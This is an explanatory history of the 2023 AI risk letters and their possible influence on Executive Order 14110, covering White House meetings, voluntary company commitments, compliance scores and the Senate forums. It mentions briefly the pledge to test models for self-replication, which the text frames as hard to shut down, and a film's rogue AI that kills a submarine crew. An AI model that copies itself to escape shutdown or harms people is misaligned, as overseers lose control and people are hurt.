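# The 2023 AI risk letters and the making of Biden's Executive Order 14110

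## The letters, earlier White House policy and the meeting of 4 May 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, scientists, executives and others signed two open letters about grave risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The March letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The May letter put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Did the letters help produce that order?

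The order was a directive to federal agencies and the broadest action on AI that the US government had taken until then. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that it also required companies that train large models to share their safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The two letters

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from new technologies, organised the March letter. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

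The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but reached the wider public a week later. Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune early on 29 March, and the institute has said that the embargoed text appeared on social media sooner than planned.

The main demand was that all AI labs halt, at once and for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had released that month. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose one. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. Other work on AI could go on. The signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on governance, with seven things as a minimum:

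- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, which help people tell synthetic material from real and help trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions with the resources to cope with economic and political disruption, above all to democracy

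This list matters more than the proposed pause for judging the letter's influence. The White House never imposed a halt, so any influence the letter had on policy came through these seven items or through general alarm.

Some of the ideas were already circulating at the companies. The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that independent review might at some point be needed before training new systems, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied that this point had come. A later rule on outside testing could therefore have come from the letter, from OpenAI, or from work that both had read. In its FAQs, the institute also suggested using a threshold for the total computation in a training run to decide which systems a pause would cover. The order later set a compute threshold too.

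More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn wrote. The PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and the total has since reached 31,810. Besides Bengio and Russell, prominent signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. Before the institute tightened its checks, some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

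The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the other letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose a policy, an agency or a deadline. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people who took the most severe risks seriously to speak up and to see how many others agreed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. They included the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers came about as close as they did that day to asking for a policy when the center's director, Dan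 Hendrycks, said in the same release that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

Both letters came before the order. So did a great deal else. Four questions help to sort out what the letters did:

1. Did the letter come before the decision that it supposedly caused?
2. Does the policy resemble what the letter asked for?
3. Do people who took part in making the policy credit the letter?
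4. Would other causes have sufficed without it?

Timing can only show that a letter came too late to influence a policy. Similarities between a letter and the order are weaker evidence than they seem, because officials and letter writers may have drawn on the same earlier proposals, and the extinction statement contains no provisions to compare. Statements by participants crediting the letters are the most direct evidence, though officials like to present a policy as their own and campaigners like to claim credit for it. Whether other causes would have produced the order anyway is the hardest question, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the letters. The best available substitute is to look at what the White House was doing before 29 March.

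### What existed before the pause letter

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Fox News listed its five principles as safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Both documents are voluntary, as MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* notes. In February Biden signed an order that told federal agencies to root out bias in the AI they use.

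The White House already had an AI policy, but several people who had advised it told Diamond, for the June 2023 CNN report *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that they had worried the administration was giving AI too little attention. By June they thought it was giving AI more. The pause letter is one possible explanation for this shift in the first half of 2023.

Diamond's sources named other causes. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee described a "wake-up call" in the federal government since the explosion of ChatGPT. Several people credited Jeff Zients, who became Biden's chief of staff in February. His office steered the work, and senior officials met two or three times a week. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked at the science office until summer 2022, said ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt, after which Congress and the White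 House stepped up their work. The article does not mention the pause letter and quotes the extinction statement only in passing, in a sentence about industry leaders and congressional hearings.

This is decent evidence that ChatGPT was enough to prompt the White House to act, though the letter could still have amplified the same fear. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also prompted the letter, so the letter and the White House's actions would tend to come close together whether or not either influenced the other.

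### Prabhakar's demonstration

The best-known episode in the White House's turn to AI is the ChatGPT demonstration that Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, arranged in the Oval Office. Sources differ on its date. If it came before the pause letter, the president's personal interest cannot have started with the letter.

Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a WIRED profile and interview, dates the demonstration to "one day in March 2023", while Diamond dates it to early April. Both describe the same event, in which aides had ChatGPT explain a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, then turn it into a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen. The prompt grew out of a joke Biden made while giving Springsteen a medal, and *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts* (2023) records that Biden began speaking at 4:50 p.m. on 21 March.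 The demonstration therefore took place between that evening and early April, and the letter became public in the middle of that period.

April seems more likely, because Diamond wrote within three months of the event and Levy wrote more than a year after it. Diamond also writes that Biden made the joke "weeks earlier", which fits early April better than the last days of March. If the event was in April, the letter came a few days before it.

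This matters less than it may seem, because AI seems to have been a White House priority before the letter's release. By Diamond's account, Biden closed the early April session by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, which had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks, or since roughly the middle of March. Prabhakar had also been teaching senior officials about the technology before she showed it to the president. She told Levy that the demonstration mainly changed Biden's sense of urgency. Levy attributes the whole sequence, from the laptop demonstration to the executive order, to the shock of ChatGPT.

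### The briefing of 30 March

The White House first responded publicly to the letter the day after its release. Near the end of a press briefing mostly about Russia's arrest of the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and a school shooting in Nashville, Peter Doocy of Fox News told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she checked that he meant the letter "released yesterday" and then pointed him to the Blueprint, which she said directly addressed a number of the challenges the letter raised. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI's risks and opportunities, but she had nothing to announce.

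Doocy then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just argued in an op-ed that a six-month pause was far too little and that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone on Earth. People in the room laughed. "We have seen the letter," Jean-Pierre said. "We understand what their concerns are." She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in the exchange. When Fox News followed up, she referred the network to the National Security Council, which had still not commented more than 24 hours later.

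One can read this as a success for the letter. Within a day, it led to the president's spokeswoman being asked about AI catastrophe, and she had to acknowledge it on the record. But she said the work had started without the letter's help. A press secretary's word alone is weak evidence of that, since she would have had reason to say the same if the process had been a week old or barely existed.

Other evidence backs her up. Also on 30 March, Prabhakar gave a speech on AI at Biden's Summit for Democracy. Ambrose (2023) reports in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that Prabhakar announced a new resource centre built on the NIST framework and described plans for a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. A federal centre cannot be set up overnight, so this one was not a reply to the open letter. Five days later Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss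 AI. In his public *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he cited the Blueprint, said companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and answered "It could be" when a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, but he did not mention the letter.

Jean-Pierre's claim that the Blueprint already dealt with the letter's concerns is weaker. Of its five principles, only the one on safe and effective systems comes close to them. The others cover discrimination, privacy and people's rights when a machine makes a decision about them. The process was older than the letter, but the letter's proposals, such as a halt on training and a register of computing clusters, went well beyond anything the process had produced so far. If the letter had an influence, it should appear in later policies on powerful models that the Blueprint did not foreshadow.

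### The meeting with chief executives

On 4 May 2023, 36 days after the pause letter became public, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. The White House readout lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Ten officials took part, including Harris, Zients, Prabhakar, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The meeting lasted more than an hour, according to McCabe's *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*. Biden dropped in, told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and asked them to educate the government on what was most needed to protect society.

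The discussion covered three topics:

- how companies could be more open about their systems with policymakers and the public
- how to evaluate, verify and validate that those systems are safe, secure and effective
- how to protect them against malicious actors and attacks

The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed and promised to keep talking, and two months later those talks yielded the first voluntary commitments.

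The administration announced three measures the same day. Officials had briefed reporters on them the evening before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), so the measures did not result from the meeting. The Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* lists them. The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25 according to *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Seven developers, including the four companies at the meeting or their subsidiaries, would open their models to public red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) at the hacker conference DEF CON in August. The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules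 on the government's own use of AI.

The measures announced that day partly resembled the pause letter's proposals, since public red-teaming is loosely similar to auditing, and research institutes to funding for safety research. But they included no new regulator, no tracking of computing power and no liability, and the letter had not asked for rules on how agencies use AI. The measures were closer to the White House's own earlier documents. Officials asked the companies to act in line with the Blueprint and the NIST framework, and "verify and validate" is standard vocabulary in the NIST document. On the press call, officials listed the dangers as deepfakes and misinformation, job losses, biased algorithms, accidents with autonomous vehicles and AI-assisted hacking, according to CNN's *Biden administration unveils an AI plan ahead of meeting with tech CEOs*. The pause letter had also raised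 propaganda and jobs, but the officials' list did not include its fear of losing control of civilisation.

The pause letter plausibly added to the pressure on the administration, but the evidence does not show that Harris would not have invited the four executives without it. The readout mentions no letter and presents the meeting as one part of a "broader, ongoing effort". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists "emergency White House meetings" among the events that followed the letter, but this is a claim about sequence, and the institute had an interest in the result. McCabe offers some independent support. He described the meeting as the administration's most visible effort so far to confront rising questions and calls for regulation, and the pause letter was among the most prominent of those calls.

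The extinction statement came out 26 days after the meeting, so it cannot have caused the meeting. The order of events suggests that the meeting had some influence on the statement, since two of the executives had already met the vice president when they signed it.

| At the 4 May meeting | Among the pause letter's prominent signatories | Among the extinction statement's displayed signatories |
|---|---|---|
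| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No | No, but technology chief Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz are |
| Sundar Pichai, Google and Alphabet | No, but three researchers at Alphabet's DeepMind are | No, but senior vice president James Manyika and DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis are |

Mostaque, the only head of a large model developer to sign both letters, was not at the meeting, though his company, Stability AI, joined the DEF CON exercise. The readout doesn't list anyone from the Future of Life Institute either. The people who spoke with the president that day ran companies whose work the signatories of the institute's letter wanted to halt. By Diamond's account, Biden did not seek a view from outside the industry until June, when he met a group of AI experts and academics in San Francisco.

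## The voluntary commitments and Bruce Reed's account of Biden's concerns

On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement was published, a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the statement's warning seriously. Kirby had been at the White House podium for about 40 minutes, mostly discussing Ukraine, China and North Korea, and this was his second-to-last question. According to the White House transcript, he replied that the administration had taken the promise and challenges of AI seriously "since coming into office". He cited the recent meeting with chief executives and said "we're taking this extremely seriously", but he announced nothing new, and no one asked a follow-up question.

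Jean-Pierre had also answered the question about the pause letter by pointing to work already under way. Kirby did not use the word "extinction", and his "this" could mean AI in general. The statement came up at the briefing within a day, but nothing in his answer suggests that it had changed anyone's plans.

### The June meeting in San Francisco

On 20 June Biden met a group of researchers and advocates at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, passed on the White House's attendance list. Besides Prabhakar and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it names eight people:

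- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of social media
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's media group
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms
- Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich of Stanford University
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry
- Sal Khan of the teaching site Khan Academy

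The list includes nobody from the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

The Spokesman-Review reported that Biden opened by saying social media had already shown the harm technology can do "without the right safeguards in place". Steyer told him that AI could worsen young people's mental health problems, and Li asked for public investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). The president seems to have been in no hurry. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes him telling the advocates to take as long as they needed, and his motorcade left about an hour and a half after the press did.

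Harris is the most interesting guest for the question of influence because he had publicly warned of human extinction but, by his own account, used his time with Biden to talk about disinformation. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), the interviewer reminded him of a talk that March in which he said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through loss of control. With the president, he concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy". His examples in the interview were a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of a bombed Pentagon.

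Harris said the group did not go into specific regulations, but that he was discussing them with officials elsewhere, and he gave liability for developers as an example. The pause letter had also called for liability. Those discussions are one way the letter's ideas could have reached the White House, though Harris did not mention the letter and the companies' pledges did not include liability.

By the day of the meeting, the administration had settled on its next steps. Fortune (2023) reported that the administration wanted commitments from private companies. A White House round-up of press coverage, archived by the American Presidency Project, includes a report that officials were laying the groundwork for policies that summer, "including executive orders". The meeting took place twelve weeks after the pause letter and three weeks after the extinction statement, so timing alone does not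 rule out either letter's influence on the decision to write an order.

### Negotiating the commitments

*Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that the commitments came out of months of discussions with the companies that began with the 4 May meeting. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, ran the AI policy process. He later told the hosts of the Sidecar Sync podcast that the companies were eager to take part but could not set common practices among themselves, since that would be collusion, so the White House brought them together (Sidecar, *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*).

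The administration consulted 20 other governments and held a separate meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Diamond reports that it also sought advice from AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry, but he does not name them. If anyone who wrote or signed the letters contributed directly to the text, they most likely did so through this advice.

On 21 July Biden received executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out under three headings:

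- **Safety:** red-team new models, with outside experts as well as staff, and share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- **Security:** protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from hackers and insiders, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- **Trust:** help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

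The companies' pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4. The pause letter used almost the same threshold, but it called for a pause in training above it, while the companies promised only to take precautions with what they built. GPT-4 was the obvious benchmark for anyone writing about AI in mid-2023, so the similarity is weak evidence that the pledges' threshold came from the letter.

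A comparison with the letter's seven minimum demands is more useful:

| Pause letter's demand | July commitments |
|---|---|
| New regulators | None |
| Tracking of powerful systems and computing power | None |
| Watermarking and provenance | Yes, for audio and visual content |
| Auditing and certification | Outside red-teaming, but no certification |
| Liability | None |
| Public money for safety research | None, though companies pledged research of their own |
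| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None, beyond support for training workers |

The companies did not agree to a pause, a licence or any penalty for breaking their commitments. Only watermarking closely matches what the letter proposed, though outside testing partly does. OpenAI had already raised independent review before the letter appeared, and Biden had his own reasons for wanting AI content labelled.

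One line in the testing pledge is closer to the extinction statement. The companies promised to give significant attention to whether models could "self-replicate", along with the risks of weapons development and cyberattacks. A system that can copy itself may be hard to shut down, so this is a worry about losing control. Officials had listed no such risk when they briefed reporters on AI's dangers in early May. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) still included the line in September.

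Loss of control entered the White House's published AI policy between May and July. The extinction statement came out in that period, but the negotiations over the pledges also took place then, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the statement. The simplest explanation is that people who already held this worry helped to write the pledges, which they could have done even without the statement. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, strongly supported the pledges in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and named self-replication among the dangers that companies would test for, but it did not claim any part in the drafting.

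On 12 September Zients and Raimondo announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Stability AI's chief executive, Mostaque, had signed both letters. The new version of the commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best, presumably because several of the newcomers had no models near the frontier. Apple joined in July 2024.

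### A "bridge" to regulation

Officials conceded to Diamond that some of the companies already did some of what they had promised, and that nobody could enforce the rest. Most already red-teamed their models internally, but the agreement by all seven to let outsiders test their systems before release was new. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that the pledges did not specify who would do the auditing. A month after his meeting with Biden, Steyer said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Global Relay reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the deal a great start but only a start. He thought its biggest omission was a duty to disclose training data.

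Reed answered that the commitments were a first step and "a bridge to where we need to go". He told Diamond that outside testing would prepare the way for government oversight, and that a regulator or licensing body might eventually do the testing. Microsoft went further than the pledge that day by backing a licensing regime for highly capable models. The July document says that managing the risks of AI will require new laws and enforcement, and the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues.

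In the fact sheet released with the pledges, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said that the administration "is currently developing an executive order". Biden signed the order just over three months later.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the wording of the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

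The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only months before, came last with 13.3%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%.

Some of the details matter more than the averages:

- **Weight security:** Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Five companies scored at all, and none met more than two of the three indicators, which caps the average at about 21%.
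- **Watermarking:** The average was 92.2%, but companies that make no audio or visual models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.
- **Sharing information with government:** Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit, for agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a body that did not exist when they made the pledge.
- **Red-teaming:** Only the same two companies had tested for every kind of risk the pledge names.

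A low score means that the researchers found no public proof, but a company might keep a promise without publishing anything about it, and there are good reasons to keep some details of weight security secret. The scores also can't show whether the companies were already doing what they promised, because the study doesn't measure what they would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the critics were partly right. The pledges have outlasted the order, since nobody withdrew them when Trump revoked it.

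### What Reed said about Biden

Reed gave his best-known account of Biden's motives to Boak and O'Brien, who published it on the day of the signing. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had come across voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire invented conversation. According to Boak and O'Brien, the prospect of fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking, and he wanted to protect older Americans from callers who imitate a relative's voice.

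A White House official gave Landers and Barr (2023) a similar account for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*. The official said Biden saw the fake pictures, some deepfake videos of himself and a demonstration of ChatGPT during a lesson in April. This further supports dating Prabhakar's demonstration to April rather than March, as Levy has it.

Regret over social media was another motive. Biden believed that the government had acted too late and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result. Diamond heard the same from officials in July, when Reed said the tech industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off oversight. Reed had a long history with this issue. He advised Common Sense Media from 2015 to 2020 and returned in 2025 to lead its AI work, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*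 (2025). That experience may have made him quicker to notice the social media comparison in Biden's thinking, but Biden made the comparison himself in San Francisco.

One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched "Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One", in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about AI going wrong, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". The idea of an AI escaping human control therefore reached the president through a film rather than the open letters.

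The film almost certainly did not start the process, since it opened in July 2023 and officials had been talking about executive orders since June. Reed presents it as adding to worries that Biden already had. Boak and O'Brien trace watermarking to the fake images, but they do not trace any provision of the order to the Entity.

The one source of outside pressure they name is labour and civil rights groups, which they describe as Democratic allies, rather than the letter writers. These groups pressed the White House to deal with the harm AI was already doing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. Vice President Harris had also convened consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July.

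In a podcast interview after leaving office, Reed was asked when the administration had realised that ChatGPT mattered. He said that some colleagues, particularly on the national security side, had been worrying about AI beforehand, but that most people in the White House did not see it coming. Part of the worry was about falling behind other countries, which is a different fear from the one in the letters. Still, some people in the White House already thought AI was dangerous before the letters were published.

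Reed also said that the voluntary commitments were the most important things in the executive order. If he was right, the first place to look for the letters' influence on the order is the negotiations of May to July. The companies took part in those, but there are no reports that the letters' organisers did. However, Reed was speaking after Trump had revoked the order, and he was defending it as a code of best practices rather than heavy-handed regulation, which gave him a reason to stress the parts that companies had accepted willingly. The order also required developers to report test results to the government, which the pledges did not.

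Reed's priorities differed greatly from those of the extinction statement. He told the hosts that AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks were "theoretical downsides" that people could lose sleep over if they wanted to. In the near term, he worried more about AI making social media worse.

### Other officials, and Barack Obama

Prabhakar described her concerns in an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming* (2023). She first mentioned people coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, then wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and privacy. She said the commitments were "only one part of it" because market pressure limits how far companies can go by themselves. When asked when the government would act, she said only that it would be "fast", and that this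 came from the president.

Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, stressed that the work began early. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, he points out that the Blueprint and the controls on selling advanced chips to China both came before ChatGPT. He says the order took much of the Blueprint's vision and made it more concrete. His account fits the order's provisions on hiring, housing and health care, but it does not explain the provisions on powerful models, which the Blueprint barely covered.

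Another of Buchanan's remarks may explain those better. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Buchanan is a good example of the sort of colleague Reed had in mind. In 2016, as a Harvard researcher, he was already writing about machine learning for policymakers, and he worked on technology at the National Security Council before becoming special adviser.

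Reed mentions neither letter in the podcast or in the remarks that Boak and O'Brien published, and Prabhakar mentions neither in her August interview. This is evidence against the letters' influence, but it does not prove that they had none. The podcast hosts did not ask Reed about the letters, and none of the published questions to Prabhakar were about them. Officials may also have picked up the letters' alarm from newspapers, colleagues or worried executives without remembering where it started.

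The White House credited at least one outsider, Barack Obama, with helping on the order. NBC News reported his involvement a few days after the signing, and Biden's and Obama's offices confirmed it for the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023). Obama and Biden discussed AI by phone in June and again over lunch. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. According to the Examiner, he played a key role in the agreement with companies on testing models before release. He also talked to industry leaders, researchers and advocates, and an aide told Landers and Barr that he raised bias and discrimination, as well as national security, with the companies. Zients called his advice "critical to our aggressive strategy".

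Obama is very unlikely to have started the policy, since the talks with the companies were already under way when Biden brought him in. But his interest in AI long predated the letters. In 2016 his White House published a report on the future of AI, and according to the Examiner, he and Biden began discussing the new AI tools in 2022.

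## The Senate AI Insight Forums and the dispute over funded fellows

While the White House was negotiating with AI companies, Congress was working on AI separately. In June 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject and promised a series of AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which outside experts would talk to senators. Several people who had written or signed the open letters took part, so the letters' ideas could have reached Washington through the forums, but most of the forums took place too late to affect the order.

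### The nine forums

Schumer ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wanted experts to challenge one another frankly, so that senators could find out where both parties might support legislation. More than 150 experts attended.

| Date in 2023 | Topics | Well-known signatories and organisers of the letters who attended |
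|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | Elon Musk (pause letter), Sam Altman (extinction statement) |
| 24 October | Innovation | Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute |
| 1 November | Workforce; high-impact uses | Daron Acemoglu (pause letter) |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy; privacy and liability | None of the best-known |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | None of the best-known |
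| 6 December | AI risks; national security | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (both letters) |

Only the first two forums took place before Biden signed the order on 30 October. More than 65 senators attended the first, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), but they could not ask questions and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about how, including whether to create a new agency. By then the White House was drafting its order and had heard from many of the same companies. Three of the four chief executives from the 4 May meeting attended the forum, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Jack Clark.

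Tegmark's appearance was the closest link between the pause letter's organisers and the order through the forums. He spoke at a session on innovation six days before Biden signed the order, when the text was probably almost finished, and the senators he addressed had no part in writing it. Two other guests that day, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House, so there is better evidence that people and ideas moved from the White House to the forums than the other way. Even that movement was limited. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who attended the forum on high-impact uses two days after the signing, told Miller she had worried that the order would affect the discussion, but "it did not at all".

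The forum closest to the letters' main concern came more than five weeks after the order. Its theme was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (MIRI, 2023). Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a double-digit figure. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of the forum.

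Nobody from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, is on the published guest lists for any of the nine forums.

### What the forums produced

Rounds told reporters after the last forums that the group was considering "five or six" bills but did not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). A week earlier Schumer had said legislation would take months rather than years. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap of suggestions for Senate committees. Its most concrete figure is a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, which an earlier national commission had set.

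The roadmap addresses some of the same issues as the pause letter, but it is much more cautious. The senators supported work on watermarking, auditing standards and research into AI risks, and asked committees to consider whether new liability standards were needed. They did not propose a pause, a new AI regulator or a register of large computing clusters. They acknowledged the "threat of potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, but they asked committees to define artificial general intelligence better and assess how likely and how dangerous it was.

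They also preferred rules based on what AI systems can do to rules based on how much computation went into training them. The order had used a compute threshold. If the forums and the White House had been drawing on a single plan, they would probably have agreed on this.

Congress has not passed a general AI law since. In September 2026, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Two months later, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress was still asking the next Congress to set safety standards.

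### The funded fellows

On 13 October 2023, between the first and second forums, Politico reported that money from Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was a leading funder of effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

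All three of Schumer's co-hosts had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

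The money reached the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship as a trial and gave almost $3 million to support the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. It trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, introduces them to government offices and think tanks, and pays them for a year or two if an office wants them. Most fellows received a base salary of $105,000, well below what a technology company would offer.

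Lazzaro cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. She calls the influence covert. That is too strong a word for the funding, since Open Philanthropy published its grants. It is a fairer description of the agency placements, because agencies don't have to report assignments under the act to the government's personnel office, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* notes.

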